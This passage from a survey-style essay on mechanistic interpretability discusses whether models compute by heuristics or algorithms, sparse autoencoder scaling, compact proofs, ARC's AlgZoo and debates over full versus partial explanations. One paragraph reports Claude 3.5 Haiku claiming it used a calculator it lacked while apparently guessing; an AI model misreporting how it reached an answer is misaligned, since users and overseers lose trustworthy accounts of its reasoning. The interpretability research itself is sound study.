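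The figure for the list of rules is an underestimate, because the labels leave out how strongly each neuron affects each answer. But a better description could shorten the list. If many of the 3,200 labels followed from a few periods and one formula, the list would be an algorithm that nobody had recognised. Feucht and colleagues' grouping of neurons by period is a partial description of this kind, but so far it covers 28 neurons in one layer.

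Description length also distinguishes Claude's method from column addition as numbers get longer. Column addition uses the same table of digits for numbers of any length. Claude's last-digit table doesn't grow either, but its estimate must be within 5 of the answer, whether the total can reach 198, as with two-digit numbers, or nearly 2 million, as with six-digit numbers. For longer numbers, the model would need either far more precise features or additional paths for the middle digits. Because the method is compact only within a limited range, it would probably also fail outside that range.

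### What shifts the balance

Even when a task has the same simple solution at every size, a larger version can be harder for a network to represent. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the movements of an agent along a line with between two and five positions. Counting steps to the left and right solves every version. All the networks predicted legal moves, but as the number of positions grew, they became worse at learning new tasks that depended on where the agent was. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating different routes to the same position alike, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78, so architecture matters as well as the task.

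*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2026, argues that the way models handle grammar falls between memorisation and full grammatical rules. Models appear to use the same mechanisms for different grammatical tasks, which pure memorisation doesn't explain. But these mechanisms are spread across many components and depend on how common the words and constructions are, whereas a full rule would treat a rare noun the same way as a common one. The survey recommends attributing an abstract rule to a model only if its behaviour persists across changes in vocabulary, word frequency and sentence structure.

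Tokenisation can prevent a network from finding an algorithm. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the trained model and found that its token vectors reflected the true coordinates only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud, from which it would be hard to calculate the distance that Newton's law requires.

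They then trained small transformers on simple waves and measured how the error in the learned positions, $1-R^2$, depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of intervals $V$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of intervals therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and compensating for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Wider token vectors helped only up to about eight dimensions. In a larger experiment with 7,000 intervals, increasing the width from 32 to 768 helped little and may have made the positions worse.

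Naganna and colleagues, like Nikankin and colleagues before them, chose to study arithmetic in models that read each whole number as one token, so their results may not apply to models that read numbers digit by digit.

Longer training sometimes favours general mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz note that when a network groks a task, its internal complexity usually falls, as it would if a shorter procedure had replaced a lookup table. According to the survey of language abilities, models first learn common words and short phrases, then rarer constructions and connections between distant words. Their representations of different languages also start out separate and gradually merge. Merging shortens a network's description, but it can produce shared heuristics as easily as shared algorithms.

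There is less evidence on model size. The survey cites Anthropic's finding that larger models have a greater share of circuitry common to several languages. In arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues found the same broad pattern in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These results suggest that larger models reuse more of their components in some areas, but not that they switch from heuristics to algorithms above a certain size.

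### One forward pass and many

All these mechanisms operate within a single forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each pass for one small step and read the result in the next. It can add two 20-digit numbers one column at a time, using the same digit-addition table for each column and carrying a 1 when needed. This written procedure is an algorithm even if every step relies on heuristics. If each of the 20 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% raises that to 98%, and checking the work can raise it further.

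Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained models to break an arithmetic task into steps. They report that this significantly improved the models' ability to carry out complex algorithms and to generalise. On the parity tasks where direct training had failed, *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* used a language model to propose programs, and this often recovered a rule that worked on new inputs. Giving a model tools but still asking it to predict the answers directly did not reliably help.

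Written steps are part of the computation only if later steps depend on them. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was finding the square root of 0.64 by taking the square root of 64, it did compute the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and its internal features suggested that it had guessed.

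Limits on what a model can do in one pass are therefore a poor guide to what it can do over thousands. Conversely, a model that solves a hard mathematics problem over many passes could be using heuristics, algorithms or any mixture of the two inside each pass.

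## What follows for explaining a model's internals

What a complete explanation of a language model would contain depends on why larger models do better. If scaling adds discrete skills, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, the explanation is a list of skills that gets longer with every larger model. If a larger network approximates the same smooth function more closely, the explanation has to describe the shape of that function, and a description of a small network should stay roughly right for a large one. If larger models mainly gain from using more distant context, researchers would look for the mechanisms that connect tokens far apart.

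Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that larger models gain mainly from less interference and more averaging over layers. If so, a larger model has much the same features as a smaller one and might even be easier to interpret. An explanation of one middle layer would also cover much of what neighbouring layers do.

### Three ways the hidden network could grow

Many interpretability researchers suspect that an ordinary dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, in which each neuron represents one feature and connects to only a few others. Superposition would let the dense network fit this larger network into fewer dimensions. To explain the dense network, researchers would have to recover the sparse one. In his 2026 essays, Michaud describes three ways the sparse network could change as the dense one grows. It could gain ever rarer parts, replace its parts with different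 ones, or gain parts that are common but hard to learn.

The cost of the rare-parts scenario follows from the discrete-skill theory. If the scaling exponent for parameters is 0.34, the use frequency of the $k$-th most common part is proportional to $k^{-1.34}$. A model with ten times as many parts therefore has a rarest part that is

$$10^{1.34} \approx 22$$

times rarer, and finding it takes about 22 times as much text. This is arithmetic within the theory, not a measurement. Nobody knows how many parts a real model has, but suppose it has a million. The model would use the rarest on about one token in 390 million, so collecting 100 examples would mean running the model on about 39 billion tokens. With ten million parts, it would take about 850 billion tokens. The nine million extra parts would together matter for only about 0.4% of tokens.

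In the theory, the network's training data have to grow by the same factor, so the amount of text the interpreter has to search stays in proportion to the training data. If recognising a part takes a tenth as many examples as learning it, the interpreter has to run the model on a tenth of its training text, whatever the model's size. An interpreter who already knows what to look for could use much less text by choosing passages that are likely to use the part.

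If scaling replaces parts of a network, an explanation of a small model may not carry over to a larger one. During training, the modular addition network similarly replaced memorised answers with the trigonometric method. But small and large models both have induction heads, so scaling doesn't replace everything.

Induction heads are also a small example of a common part that is hard to learn. A model can use them in almost any text, yet one-layer transformers of the standard design don't form them. A researcher trying to explain a part like this has plenty of examples to study, so the difficulty is more likely to be that the mechanism has many pieces that make sense only together.

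In principle, researchers could tell the scenarios apart by matching the parts of a small model with those of a larger one. If many of the small model's parts have no match, that would suggest the larger model has replaced them. If the old parts remain, how often the larger model uses its new parts would show whether they are rarely needed or just hard to learn. This comparison requires a method that reliably finds the same parts each time, and sparse autoencoders, the most widely used candidate, have trouble doing so.

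### What larger sparse autoencoders find

The first results from large dictionaries fitted the rare-parts scenario. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers looked for features for individual chemical elements in Claude 3 Sonnet, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer elements. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why dictionaries represent common features first, using a calculation like the one behind the quantization model. If every feature is either present or absent and takes up one dictionary entry, an autoencoder with $N$ entries does best by representing the $N$ most common features.

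A feature manifold can take up many entries. When the researchers trained autoencoders on points spread around a circle, adding entries kept lowering the loss slightly, because each entry could cover a shorter arc. The improvement stopped only after the circle had taken up dozens of entries. An autoencoder might therefore keep dividing up a common manifold instead of representing rare features.

Suppose that feature $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, that only the most common feature is a manifold, and that the loss on it falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ entries. One more entry on the manifold then saves an amount proportional to $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while an entry for a new feature saves an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation makes the two savings equal, so the number of features found is

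$$i \approx \beta^{-1/(1+\alpha)}\, n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, nearly all the entries eventually go to the manifold. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The formula gives almost the same number for $\beta = 0.05$. With these values, an autoencoder with ten times as many entries would find only about five times as many features.

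Whether real autoencoders behave like this is unknown. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often the entries of two autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 model are active. The frequencies fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they inferred an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition this exponent is $1+\alpha$, so taken literally, the measurements make $\alpha$ negative, which the theory doesn't allow. They also warn that the entries may not correspond one-to-one to features.

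The researchers measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is small enough to cause trouble. But features in real networks usually vary in strength as well as direction. When strength varied too, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. They consider this the best argument against the worry. They also found few entries pointing in nearly the same direction in the Gemma autoencoders, whereas crowding on a manifold should produce many.

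Dividing up a manifold is one form of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A transcoder, a related method, uses a dictionary to imitate a feed-forward layer. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues describe, the number of active transcoder entries rose with the size of the dictionary at both sizes tested. The number of features such a method finds therefore depends on the researcher's settings as well as the model.

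A dictionary can also reproduce activations well without finding the features that generated them. Shi and colleagues describe a test with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another type recovered nearly all of them. The explained variance would not have revealed that the first two types had failed.

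Networks trained on chess offer a more realistic test, because the state of the board is known. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1 for having entries that recognise particular board properties. Linear classifiers trained to recognise the same properties scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had missed much of the board information in the activations.

Sparse autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this remainder, which they called "dark matter", in 2024. Some of it may consist of extremely rare features, which larger dictionaries would gradually capture. It may also include structure that a sum of a few fixed directions can't describe, and larger dictionaries would help much less with that.

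The part of a network's activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained matters to the network's behaviour. In a study of grammatical agreement in the smallest Pythia model, researchers kept this remainder as an extra component. Circuits of about 100 dictionary entries then accounted for most of the behaviour, while accounting for even half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing the remainder from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

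### Why overlapping features are hard to read separately

Even with a perfect list of features, an interpreter would still face interference. In a residual stream of width 1,000, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps add up to an error of about 0.3 in the reading of any one feature. At a width of 4,000, the error would be about 0.16, so under the superposition theory, wider models should be easier to read.

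The network may not make the same errors, because its later layers are nonlinear. For example, two rarely active features can share a single dimension if one raises its value and the other lowers it. A ReLU can separate them almost perfectly, since they are seldom active together, but any linear reading leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap more generally. To read every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number active at once, while more elaborate decoding needs a width roughly proportional to that number. An interpreter who reads along one direction at a time may therefore miss information that the network can use.

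Overlap also makes the connections between features harder to identify. Researchers often estimate how strongly one feature affects another by combining the weights between them with the features' directions. Suppose feature A is meant to activate feature C with a weight of 1, and feature B has an overlap of 0.1 with A. The calculation then shows a weight of 0.1 from B to C, although that connection serves no purpose in the network. Ignoring weak connections would solve the problem if all the intended ones were strong. In a one-layer language model that Shi and colleagues discuss, however, some of one feature's intended connections were no stronger than some caused by interference, so no threshold could separate the two. The researchers who reported this result said they had low confidence in it.

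### Measuring an explanation by the proof it yields

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a strict test of whether someone understands a network, in which they use their explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much.

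Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward layers, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Without this explanation, a proof requires running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. Still shorter proofs use the full explanation and replace the attention calculation with approximations. In the table, proof length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to check the proof, and the last column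 counts the quantities that the explanation leaves to be measured.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower, although the network is the same. Part of that loss is due to the proof technique. Without one algebraic refinement, the guarantee falls to 35%, so the score depends on the prover's skill as well as the quality of the explanation.

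Proofs give such loose guarantees because they have to assume the worst about anything unexplained. Suppose a network's answer leads by 5 logits, and 100 small, unexplained effects each shift the lead by 0.1 in an unpredictable direction. Together they typically shift it by about 1, too little to change the answer, but if they all reduced the lead, they would cut it by 10 and the answer would change. To rule that out, the proof needs an explanation of why the effects don't line up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't add up.

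This method is hard to apply to a bag of heuristics. A proof for Nikankin and colleagues' addition circuit would have to cover thousands of approximate rules, their exceptions, and their combined effect. The explanation "many weak rules that usually agree" is short, but it doesn't guarantee the answer to any particular sum.

A long list of neurons can still have a short description. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that the feed-forward layer in a modular addition network approximates an integral by a sum, with the neurons supplying the terms. For a layer the size of the one Nanda and colleagues studied, evaluating every input takes about 840 million multiplications. The paper's ideal is a calculation that goes through the weights once and the inputs once, which would take about 80,000 steps.

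*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced it. Their main weakness is scale, as the 2024 proofs covered only tiny networks without feed-forward layers. Those proofs also gave no new insight into how the networks work.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, shows how quickly the difficulty grows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released it in January 2026. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance derived from the network's structure instead of from sample runs. It measures the explanation's size in bits, by adding up how surprising each fact about the weights would be to someone who didn't know it.

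The smallest example is a model with 10 parameters that finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. Explaining the model took about 40 bits, 22 of them for two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. ARC's standard for full understanding is that the explanation takes as many bits as training needed to select the weights, and 40 bits plausibly meets it.

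ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that does the same with three numbers. It has not managed this for a 432-parameter network that takes ten numbers. The researchers worked out that 5 of that network's 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, leaving out certain positions. Most of the others have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations build up.

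### The case for reverse-engineering whole models

Supporters of full reverse engineering can answer that earlier attempts divided networks into the wrong units. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. Each component reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The components add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter on any given input.

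In their largest reported test, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They split 28 million of these into 38,912 components, of which about 7,000 remained in use. When they allowed half as many components, or up to four times as many, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is encouraging because the count seems to depend more on the model than on the researcher's settings, unlike the count of active transcoder entries.

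The method aims to train the components so that those it marks as unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination, but it succeeds only partly. A deliberate 320-step search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. No independent researchers have yet checked the method or shown that it separates intended connections from interference.

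In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers to be easier to explain by fixing most of the weights at zero. They then isolated the parts needed for simple tasks. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. The circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few connections that people can follow.

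Making the weights sparser makes the model easier to interpret but less capable, and making the model larger improves this tradeoff. The OpenAI researchers have not yet kept these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of Chinchilla's size. An explanation of a sparse model doesn't explain the dense models that people use unless both compute the same way. The researchers report early results in adapting the method to existing dense models.

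Circuit tracing works on much larger models, one prompt at a time. Anthropic's researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of a Claude model with transcoders whose entries can write to several later layers, then traced how active entries affected one another. With this method, they found the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59. On the chosen prompt, the replacement reproduces the original model exactly, but only because extra terms correct the transcoders' errors. It also takes the attention patterns from the original run, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. The method therefore produces detailed but partial explanations of a large model.

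### The case for answering specific questions

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that interpretability researchers should mostly stop aiming for complete explanations and instead use whatever partial understanding helps with a specific problem. The chess results support this view, since a simple classifier was far better than a general dictionary at detecting whether a network represents a particular fact about the board. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the features found so far are useful for detecting and changing some behaviours, even though the methods have known failures.

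The discrete-skill theory also gives some support to partial explanations. If the $k$-th most common part is used with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.34}$, the 10,000 most common of a million parts would account for about 97% of all uses. A researcher could then describe most of what such a model normally does after studying 1% of its parts.

But people often want to know about the remaining 3%. A harmful behaviour might appear only in unusual situations and depend on parts that are almost never active. Partial methods are also better at showing that something is present than at showing that it is absent. If a dictionary misses half of the known properties of a chessboard, finding no feature for deception in a language model is weak evidence that the model never deceives.

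ARC's *AlgZoo* takes the ambitious side of this debate. It argues that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks that the networks in its collection perform, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should first be able to explain these networks. But ARC accepts that partial success could have practical uses, such as estimating the probability of very rare behaviour. For most of its larger examples, ARC would consider matching the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation a major breakthrough.

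### Whether mechanism is the right level

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the goal itself is mistaken. They see large networks as complex systems whose behaviour can't be reduced to a short account of their smallest parts, and recommend studying larger patterns of activation instead. The compact proofs quantify this problem for a network with a single attention head, where shortening the proof from 34 million operations to 2 million reduced the guaranteed accuracy by a quarter. If a network that small is this hard to compress, a model with billions of parameters may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow.

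Studying detailed mechanisms has still produced knowledge that would be hard to get from a higher level. Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism they found to predict that inserting "@@" would disrupt Claude's line breaks, an error that nothing about the text as a whole suggests. The levels also aren't entirely separate. For example, the J-space experiments on Claude studied a broad pattern of activation by intervening on individual directions.

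The argument about complexity also depends on the assumption that a person has to read the explanation. ARC wants algorithms that find and use explanations automatically, and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". A computer could check an explanation with a billion parts, provided that the computation required grows no faster than that of running the model. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the plan to use such explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour an "ambitious bet". The 432-parameter network is an early test of the plan. When ARC published the collection, its estimates for that network were not yet competitive with random sampling.
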